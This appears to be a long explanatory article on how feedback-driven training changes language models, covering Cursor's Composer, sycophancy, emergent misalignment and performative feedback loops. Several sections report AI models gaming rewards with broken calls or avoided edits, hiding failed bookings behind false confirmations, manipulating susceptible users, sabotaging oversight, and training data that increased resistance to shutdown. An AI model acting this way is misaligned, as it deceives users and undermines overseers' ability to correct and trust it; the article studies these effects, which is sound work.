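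Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 point, a failed one loses 1, and a discarded one counts as 0. On a task that the model completes 30% of the time, a genuine attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average. A broken call is discarded, so it scores higher, as it would on any task where the model succeeds less than half the time. Learning this trick doesn't require insight, although Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" how to do it. If broken calls occasionally happen on hard tasks, training will make them more common there. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. Under the scoring rule above, a broken call would then lose 1 point, so any attempt with some chance of success would be better.

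The other case was subtler because the behaviour was sometimes desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Programmers want a question when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward kept the incentive to ask in place however rarely the model edited. Cursor's engineers saw in their monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward to stabilise it.

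Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5 nevertheless showed improvements. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before replies fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and some users may have been happier because the model was faster. Users seem to have responded slightly better to Composer, but these figures don't measure whether its code was correct more often.

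### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product gives a model more gaps to exploit, since any step from data collection to scoring can contain one. But they argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulated test, a model that cheats receives a higher score, whereas real programmers have work to finish and will complain if the model doesn't help. Cursor can therefore treat each attempted hack as a bug report and use it to improve its training.

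The argument depends on a condition that the team states openly, which is that the reward truly captures what users want. Under that condition, a higher reward "by definition, leads to a better model". Reward hacking happens when the condition fails, so the argument can't assume it. The outcome then depends on whether users will notice the failure and react in a way the engineers can recognise.

Real users tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in an A/B test, and their reactions counted in its favour. User feedback was later among the signals OpenAI was watching when it recognised the problem, but by then the update had gone out across ChatGPT. Meta also tested with real users, who gave the most hearts to the version that said goodbye too often. The researchers found that fault by reading replies and counting words.

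Programmers can expose a model's faults more easily than most users can. If Composer avoids an edit, the programmer can see that the code hasn't changed, and usually responds within an hour. A person who asks ChatGPT whether to quit a job may enjoy the encouragement and never learn whether the advice was good. Even so, Cursor discovered that Composer was asking too many clarifying questions because its engineers were tracking how often the model edited code. The company expects future versions to work for hours before a user checks the result. Feedback would then come less often, but users would be judging finished work.

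Cursor's argument holds best when users can quickly check the result and engineers also monitor something other than the reward. Neither condition helps much with flattery, which gives users what they seem to want when they rate the response.

### Simulated users and manipulation aimed at a few

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor used reactions from real people. Experiments with simulated users can explore harms that would be unethical to test on the public. They show what training does when users react in a particular way, but they can't show how many real people react that way.

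In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the team trained the model towards the conversations with the best ratings and away from those with the worst, then collected new conversations with the updated version. They created about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

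| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish and leave out its consequences |
| Travel and other bookings | An apparently successful booking | Hide the error, claim success, or discourage the booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Play down the dangers so that the user took the risk |
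| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking experiment resembles the airline's refund problem. The booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the failure usually earned a bad rating, while a false confirmation earned a good one. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and the team found similar effects in another family of models with up to 27 billion weights.

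In those experiments, the model could gain any simulated user's approval by harmful means. Williams and colleagues recognised that this was unrealistic, especially for the therapy-style conversations, so they reduced the share of susceptible users in those conversations to 2%. The model learned to encourage harmful wishes when talking to those users and to behave appropriately with nearly everyone else.

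Training for approval can reward harmful behaviour even when only a small minority of users like it. In a group of 1,000 users, for example, 980 might like good advice while 20 susceptible users prefer harmful encouragement. If each user adds 1 point for a reply they like and subtracts 1 point for a reply they dislike, giving everyone good advice scores 960, and giving everyone harmful encouragement scores −960. Giving harmful encouragement to the 20 and good advice to the rest scores 1,000, the highest possible total. In an A/B test against good advice for everyone, this would raise approval from 98% to 100%.

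This strategy works only if the model can recognise the 20 users. In the main experiment, their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the model also targeted such users when the text contained different cues. Real chatbots can pick up similar cues from what users reveal about themselves, particularly if they remember earlier conversations.

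The team's attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. They added examples from standard safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data, but this had little effect on the therapy-style manipulation. They also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the false confirmations. But the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning a trip to New York because of the weather, and the filter was worse at detecting this behaviour.

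Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected little of the harmful behaviour. Scores often stayed close to those of the original model, and when only 2% of the therapy-style users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. Adding safety data even improved the scores while the harmful encouragement continued. Tests built from ordinary prompts probably lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations from the training data instead, although their automated judge recognised blatant encouragement much better than subtle steering.

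The researchers acknowledge that they ran no experiments with real users and that the advice setting is unrealistic. Their simulated users also gave far more feedback than people do. If susceptible users made up 2% of Meta's audience and left hearts at the usual rate, they would produce about two hearts per 100,000 messages. A large service might still collect thousands of them, but nobody has shown that such a weak signal would have the same effect. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor report no targeting of this kind, though they would be unlikely to detect it from average ratings.

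### Competing for an audience

Companies also use language models to write advertisements and posts, where approval means a sale or a like. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, versions of Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign speeches or social-media posts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles, and were instructed to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different biographies.

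Each audience member chose between two versions of a message. El and Zou fine-tuned the writing model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience members had thought of the messages. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' output on 1,024 new sources per task for problems such as misleading claims, or figures that didn't appear in the source. The table gives some results for the second method.

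| Task and model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading claims | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misleading claims | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Figures not in the source | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Figures not in the source | 5.08% → 6.41% |
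| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Figures not in the source | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Figures not in the source | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Most of the problems became more common, but many of the increases were small. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. The largest change was in Qwen's social-media posts, where the share with unsupported figures nearly tripled. Llama became more accurate on the same task and still won more contests, so winning over the audience didn't always require making things up.

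The paper's summary presents the trade-off as a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the detailed results show that those figures come from different training methods. The method that gained about 6.3 percentage points in Llama's sales contests came with a 5.7% rise in misleading claims. The method that gained 5.9 points came with the 14.0% rise.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with audience members described only by characteristics such as age, education and income. Misleading sales claims and populist campaign language increased again, by 18.0% and 19.3% on average. Unsupported figures in campaign speeches showed no average change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social-media posts fell by 5.7%. The harms that competition for approval produced therefore depended partly on who was giving the approval.

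El and Zou also showed 38 paid participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the newer description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the result with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that training on simulated approval can make a model more persuasive to real people. It doesn't show that dishonesty caused the improvement, because the participants only stated which description they preferred. El and Zou suggest that real users might recognise invented details and penalise them, but they haven't tested this by training a model on real users' choices.

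## Why does a change made for one purpose alter behaviour elsewhere?

Meta's chatbot said goodbye too often because users gave hearts to its goodbyes. An update can also change replies that training did not reward, in conversations unlike any in the training data. This happens because a language model is a neural network, which uses the same weights to help produce replies about refunds, recipes and bereavement, rather than a separate set for each behaviour. Training that adjusts those weights for one purpose therefore affects the others.

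A model with only three weights, *a*, *b* and *c*, can show the effect. Suppose the airline assistant's sympathy with stranded passengers equals *a* + *b*, and its agreement with passengers' mistaken claims equals *a* + *c*. The engineers train it on sympathetic replies until sympathy has risen by 1. Since *a* and *b* contribute equally, training raises each by 0.5. Because agreement also depends on *a*, it rises by 0.5 too, although no training example contained a mistaken claim.

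For a small update to a real model, the calculation is the same but has more terms. It multiplies each weight's effect on the trained behaviour by its effect on some other behaviour, then adds up the products. If the sum is positive, the other behaviour becomes more common, and if it is negative, less common. Engineers can estimate this sum for a behaviour they have thought of, but not for every behaviour a model has.

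*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier version of this problem, which engineers at Google met while running prediction systems. If a model uses many inputs and the typical values of one change, retraining may alter the weight the model gives to all the others. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, as can changing the training settings or the choice of data. The paper calls this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle is a warning based on experience and does not estimate how large the changes will be.

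Side effects can arise in three ways. A habit that training encouraged in one setting can appear in others (transfer). A model can lose an ability because the new training data never requires it (forgetting). Changes that passed their tests separately can cause problems when combined (interaction).

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

One of the best-documented cases of transfer is ChatGPT's increased use of the word "goblin". After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

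The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt partly explained the quirk, but mentions of creatures were also becoming more frequent from one model to the next, so the investigators suspected the training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. One reward signal stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI had designed it to encourage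 the Nerdy personality and had not meant to reward mentions of creatures.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit was limited to those replies, the investigators tracked how often the creatures appeared during training with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions had doubled from 100 to 200 per 10,000 replies with the prompt, they would also have roughly doubled without it, perhaps from 2 to 4.

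The habit then got into the training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics as well. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward that favoured creatures, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

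This explanation has better support than OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because the investigators compared outputs for the same task and followed the habit through training. It still isn't conclusive, since something else in the training could have raised both rates and OpenAI has not reported a run that removed only the Nerdy reward. OpenAI could also count this side effect by searching for a word, which it could not do for a greater readiness to agree with users.

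### Warmer replies and more wrong answers

Many developers try to make their chatbots friendlier, on the assumption that tone is separate from content. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested that assumption on five models, including GPT-4o. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy, then fine-tuned the five models on the rewritten replies.

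The team tested each model before and after warmth training, asking up to 500 questions from each of four tests covering general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the original and warmth-trained models changed when the team added a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the question.

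| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and an expression of deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user said they were feeling down and thought the Earth was flat. The original model replied that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model sympathised and agreed that it is flat. The paper's summary reports that errors rose by 10 to 30 points, well above most of these averages.

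Any fine-tuning might have damaged the models, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models' replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the 7.4-point increase in errors to 7.0. These checks are strong evidence that the warm style caused the errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

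It is less clear why warmth has this effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they want to be kind, so warmth and agreement appear together in the text that models learn from. In the three-weight model, this would mean that *a* is large. A warm system prompt without the fine-tuning sometimes produced similar errors, but they were smaller and less consistent.

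The airline could easily miss this side effect. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, and the warm models refused harmful requests at similar rates. However, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that warmth training weakened models' safety under adversarial prompts, so the effect on safety probably depends on the model, the training data or the test.

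Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and that messages combining sadness, a mistaken belief and a factual question may be rare. But the airline's passengers are often upset and mistaken about the rules at the same time.

### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

Transfer can change much more than a model's tone. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means showing an intention to harm or control people, or encouraging illegal or unethical acts.

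Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. According to Nature Asia's summary of the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. These answers included violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humanity.

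Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and tested when it occurs. They generated bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. Every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of good advice did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

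| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice written by a model | Broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice | Broad misalignment |
| Fine-tuning on a mixture of correct and incorrect answers | Depended on the share of incorrect answers |
| Reward hacking on real coding tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Fine-tuning on data written by people | Broad misalignment only if the original was already slightly misaligned or the new model was slightly incoherent |

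The last two rows are the closest to an ordinary update and show the mildest effects. A company that trains a model on its users' conversations will include some bad answers by mistake, as the airline does when its agents approve wrong refunds. Wang's results give little reason to expect such mistakes to produce a model that recommends bank robbery, but an increase in deception would still be serious.

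Later work suggests that the spread follows a pattern. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the numbers that a model computes internally when it reads a prompt. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far these numbers for each of 822 test prompts were from the average for the training prompts. After the fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to draw more malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance rose.

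That figure overstates how well anyone could predict a single reply, because Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from each model's best layer. It is still evidence that "changes everything" isn't literally true, because the effect fades with distance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the misbehaviour was broad but uneven, and that a model's internal state before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would be affected.

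Seemingly trivial details of the training data also matter. When Li's team kept the content of the data but changed its format, such as by rewriting bad medical advice as computer functions, misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. The length of replies can also mislead researchers about repairs. Wang and colleagues used only 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports an almost immediate recovery at first, but traces most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad examples. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned again and then repair them.

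Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang's team found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o associated with villainous characters, including one they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening that pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. On this account, a model learns about villains from its initial training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes it act like one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar patterns in four openly available models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that researchers can identify the relevant pattern before any harmful fine-tuning.

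Li and colleagues reject this explanation. After fine-tuning, a model's malice depended on how far a prompt was from the training data, but this was not so when they simply told the model in its prompt to be evil. They also tried to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing the pattern linked to misalignment in a version trained on insecure code, but the model became more misaligned. These results are evidence against a single evil character causing every case. They don't rule out several such patterns, each strengthened by bad data mainly for prompts that resemble that data.

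For an engineer checking an update, the more immediate problem is measuring what changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. A model with a low overall rate could also have a large shift in one behaviour.

### Losing what the new data leaves out

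In the three-weight model, the engineers could have prevented the side effect by including examples in which the assistant corrects a mistaken passenger. Training would then have lowered *c* to compensate for the rise in *a*. Without such examples, training does not counteract the side effect. The same omission can cause forgetting. If the April training data contains no questions about travelling with pets, the update can make the assistant's answers to them worse, and training will not penalise the decline.

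To guard against one kind of forgetting, Ibrahim and colleagues included refusals in their warmth data. A dataset without any might have taught the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Their smallest model, with 8 billion weights, still lost 8.6 points on the test of broad knowledge, and they suggest that small models may be more vulnerable to such losses.

Another safeguard, which Meta used when it trained on hearts, is a penalty for departing from the old version. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain what had influenced its answers, for example whether it would have answered a multiple-choice question differently without a hint from the user. The explanations described the model's existing behaviour, so the training was not meant to change its answers, but they changed anyway. A penalty for departing from the original answers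 reduced this drift but did not eliminate it, and even a weak penalty helped considerably. Guo's team measured changed answers, which were not necessarily worse, so the experiment shows how forgetting could begin more than how much a model forgets.

This kind of penalty compares the old and new versions on a set of prompts. If the airline's set contains no questions about pets, the penalty protects answers about pets only indirectly, through any weights they share with answers to the prompts in the set.

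### Changes that pass their tests separately

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update combined changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten optional changes can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more.

Even a real improvement to one part of a system can make the whole less accurate. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a system that combines predictions from several models. The combination works well when the models make different mistakes, because one can make up for another. It gets worse if an improved model makes the same mistakes as the rest.

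The airline could run into this if it used a second model to check refunds. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 100 are wrong, and the checker misses 20% of the errors, so 20 wrong refunds go through. An update then reduces the assistant's errors to 60, but the remaining ones are subtle and the checker misses half of them. The number of wrong refunds that go through rises by 50%, to 30, even though a test of the assistant alone would show 40% fewer errors.

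Fixing an old fault can also cause errors in software that has adapted to it. If the assistant always calculates refunds €10 too low, another team may have built a correction that adds €10. Fixing the assistant then makes every refund €10 too high. Sculley and colleagues describe systems in which a second model learns to correct the first and a third corrects the second, until improving any one of them makes the whole system worse. They also warn that other teams may use a model's outputs without telling its maintainers, who then can't know what an update will break.

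These problems don't require a neural network with shared weights, so better control over training would not remove them. Engineers have to test the assembled system, including the parts they didn't change.

### Could anyone have foreseen the change by reading the data?

Insecure code looks suspicious, but data that looks harmless can also have side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset that Anthropic used to teach business skills to its model Claude Opus 4.7. It turned out after the model's release that the dataset had made it more dishonest.

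Researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, so Ye's team built an automated search for more. In November 2026, they published 6,575 such datasets, most with about 150 questions and answers. Each made a small model show one of eight behaviours more often, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or writing as if it lived in the nineteenth century. One dataset contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. When the team trained five other models on the collection, 72% of the datasets produced the same side effect in all five. The side effects therefore come largely from the data, so someone could in principle predict them from it.

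Ye and colleagues tested whether experts could predict these effects by showing machine-learning researchers 64 of the datasets and asking which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions from 21 researchers, of which 63% were right. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours and the team accepted any of them as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier language model, was right 86% of the time.

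Both scores are less impressive than they look, because about 67% of the datasets increased resistance to shutdown, and anyone who gave that answer every time would have outscored the researchers. The language model gave it often, and it accounted for most of the model's correct answers beyond the intended behaviours. A stricter count accepts only the behaviour that the search targeted, which makes the chance rate 12.5%. On that count, the researchers scored 21% and the language model 57%. So the model did find real clues in the data that most of the experts missed, though the experts spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset.

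The study doesn't show how often engineers would miss the side effects of ordinary training data. Ye's team searched for datasets whose effects were hard to guess, so the task was harder than usual. Many of the effects were also modest, and some did not reappear when the team repeated the training. But the task was easier than real maintenance in one way, because the researchers chose from a list of eight behaviours, and an engineer reading the airline's March conversations has no such list.

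## What happens when a model's outputs shape the feedback for its next version?

An engineer who reads the airline's March conversations is partly seeing the effects of the March assistant. If the assistant mentions vouchers first, more passengers ask for them. The log shows strong demand for vouchers, and a version trained on that log will mention them even more readily. This is a closed loop, in which the model's outputs change what people do and the record of their behavior trains the next version. A model can also influence its successor directly, as when ChatGPT's goblin habit re-entered the training data. The effect is harder to spot when it runs through people, because their reactions look like independent evidence.

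### When does a deviation grow?

Suppose the share of requests that the March assistant hands to human agents is 8 percentage points too high, and each update multiplies that deviation by the same number, *k*. After *n* updates, the deviation is 8 × *k*^*n* percentage points. A negative figure in the table means the assistant hands over too few requests.

| *k* | March | April | May | June | After ten updates |
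|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 13.8 | 49.5 |
| −1.1 | 8 | −8.8 | 9.7 | −10.6 | 20.7 |

At *k* = 0.5, feedback halves the fault each month, and it soon disappears. At *k* = 1.2, the fault grows about sixfold in ten monthly rounds. This could happen if passengers get used to being handed over and start asking for an agent straight away, which teaches the next version to hand over more. The first month's increase is only 1.6 points, which an engineer could easily mistake for noise.

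At *k* = −1.1, each correction overshoots. Passengers complain about too many handovers, the engineers correct in the other direction by 2.1 times the deviation, and in April passengers complain that they can't reach anyone. A larger correction would make the swings worse. If the engineers halved their correction, *k* would be −0.05 and the first update would remove almost all of the deviation.

Real loops don't have a constant *k*, and no deviation can grow past 100%. The engineers also rarely know what *k* is.

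### When does repeated retraining settle?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out a condition under which a loop of this kind dies down. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Their result uses the following symbols. (β has a different meaning here from the one in Shapira's formula for training on rewards.)

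| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights; θₜ are the weights of version *t* |
| *z* | One example, such as a borrower's details and whether the borrower repaid |
| *D*(θ) | The distribution of examples that arises while the model with weights θ is in use |
| ℓ(*z*; θ) | The loss, a penalty for the model's error on example *z* |
| ε | Sensitivity: how far the distribution can shift when the weights move by a distance of 1 |
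| γ | Curvature: how steeply, at the least, the loss bends upwards as the weights move away from their best values |
| β | Smoothness: how much, at the most, the slope of the loss can change when the weights or the example move by a distance of 1 |

The team measured shifts in the distribution using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the examples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

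At each update, the developer collects examples from *D*(θₜ) and sets θₜ₊₁ to the weights with the lowest average loss on them. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the loss has curvature γ and smoothness β, and ε < γ/β, repeating this step leads to a single stable model, one that retraining on the data it produces would leave unchanged.

If two versions are a distance of 1 apart, their data differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. A steeply curved loss has a well-defined lowest point that is hard to shift, so the best weights move by at most εβ/γ. This ratio is an upper limit on the size of *k*, and if it is below 1, every round of retraining brings the versions closer together. With γ = 1 and β = 2, the guarantee holds as long as ε is below 0.5.

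Often only part of the data reacts to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that this makes the condition for retraining to reach a stable point easier to meet. If at least half of the data is independent of the model, the guarantee holds even if people are twice as sensitive to the model. However, large changes from outside can move the stable point between updates, so the model may keep adjusting without settling.

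### A stable model can still be a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to illustrate the difference between a stable model and a good one, and the same mathematics applies to the airline's vouchers. Suppose that 70% of holidaymakers and 30% of business travellers would accept a voucher for a cancelled flight if staff treated everyone alike. The airline trains a model to predict who will accept, and staff push vouchers harder on passengers with high predictions. This shifts the actual acceptance rate by a quarter of the difference between the prediction and 50%.

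The first version predicts that each holidaymaker has a 50% chance of accepting a voucher, and 70% accept. The second version predicts 70%, so staff press holidaymakers harder and 75% accept. The third predicts 75%, and over later versions both the prediction and the acceptance rate settle at about 76.7%. The predictions are then accurate and retraining no longer changes them, but some holidaymakers accept only because staff pressed them.

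The stable model doesn't have the lowest possible error. If the airline predicted 90% for holidaymakers and 10% for business travellers, the real rates would move to 80% and 20%. The average squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170, because people within each group would behave more alike and be easier to predict. A developer who minimised error across the whole loop would therefore have a reason to influence passengers' behaviour more.

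Perdomo's team calls a model's average loss on the data it produces its performative risk. They proved that the stable model and the model with the lowest risk have similar weights if people react weakly and the loss meets certain conditions. This may guarantee little, because *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest risk of all, by an arbitrarily large margin. In its example, this happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where retraining is certain to converge. Engineers would see each version differ less from the last while the system approached the model with the highest risk. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

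### Why the guarantee does not cover large neural networks

The proof assumes a loss with a single lowest point and a minimum curvature around it. A large neural network's loss has no single lowest point, because swapping two of the network's internal units, along with all their connections, gives different weights that produce exactly the same outputs. This matters because Perdomo and colleagues found that without strong curvature, retraining can fail no matter how slightly people react. In their example, the best weight flips between 1 and −1 forever.

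The proof also assumes that a model produces the same data every time someone deploys it. But the airline's passengers remember last month's version, and a strike can change what they ask about. With limited data, the theorem requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features in each, which is unrealistic for text. The theorem also assumes that retraining finds the best possible weights, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning engineers start from the old weights and stop early. The team proved a similar result for small training steps, but it relies on the same assumption about curvature.

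*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, emphasises that retraining has no guarantee of convergence if any of the conditions on curvature, smoothness or sensitivity fails. The airline's updates may still settle, but it can't calculate in advance whether they will, and has to track particular behaviours over several cycles to find out.

### Police records that follow the police

In predictive policing, software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. The officers record the crimes they discover, and those records feed the next prediction. The software gets no information about a neighbourhood without patrols unless residents report crimes there.

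*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this process as an urn of coloured balls. A town has one officer and two neighbourhoods. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows which neighbourhood the crime was in. Every day, a randomly drawn ball determines where the officer goes. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

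Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The goal is to divide patrols in proportion to crime, so B should get about 52% of them. In the model, B's share eventually approaches 100%. If the two rates are equal, the model settles on a random split that depends on the initial records, and further patrols never reveal that the neighbourhoods have the same crime rate.

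When crime rates are this similar, the drift can take a very long time. If the records start equal and grow at the urn's average rates, B's record must grow about 2,000-fold before the officer goes there twice as often as to A. Larger differences in crime rates speed up the drift. Discarding old records also speeds it up, because each new record shifts the balance more when fewer are kept.

The researchers then simulated patrols in Oakland, California, using historical records and estimates of drug use. The busier of the two regions with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols. When they updated the urn only with crimes that officers discovered, and gradually removed old ones, it eventually sent every patrol to the busier region. Giving equal weight to residents' reports reduced the error but did not remove it, even though the researchers assumed that reports reflected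 the true amount of crime. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right share.

Ensign and colleagues corrected the loop by filtering the data, without changing the prediction software. The filter discarded a larger share of the crimes police discovered in neighbourhoods they were more likely to visit. Suppose officers spend 90 days in neighbourhood A and 10 in neighbourhood B, and find one crime a day in each. The raw records show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the filter drops 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, 9 remain for each, correctly showing equal crime rates. The filter doesn't apply to residents' reports, since those don't depend on where officers went.

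With the filter, both the urn and PredPol came close to the right shares, although PredPol's results were still noisy. The simulations assumed that officers and residents recorded crime at its true rate, but the researchers acknowledge that real reporting varies by area and type of crime. Without that assumption, the runaway loop remains, but the filter may not correct it.

The airline could use the same idea for refund errors. If agents check 90% of the refunds that a model marks as risky and 10% of the others, most of the errors they find will be in the first group, which will seem to confirm the model's risk ratings. Counting each error from the second group nine times as heavily would remove that distortion. This works only if the airline knows how likely each refund was to be checked and checks some of every kind.

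### Warnings that prevent the events they predict

Hospitals use models to warn clinicians that a patient may deteriorate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a warning can become self-fulfilling. In its hypothetical example, a hospital doesn't offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Clinicians withhold ECMO and the patient dies. After several years of such decisions, retraining lowers the estimate for similar patients to 0%. The model looks accurate, and nobody learns whether ECMO would have helped.

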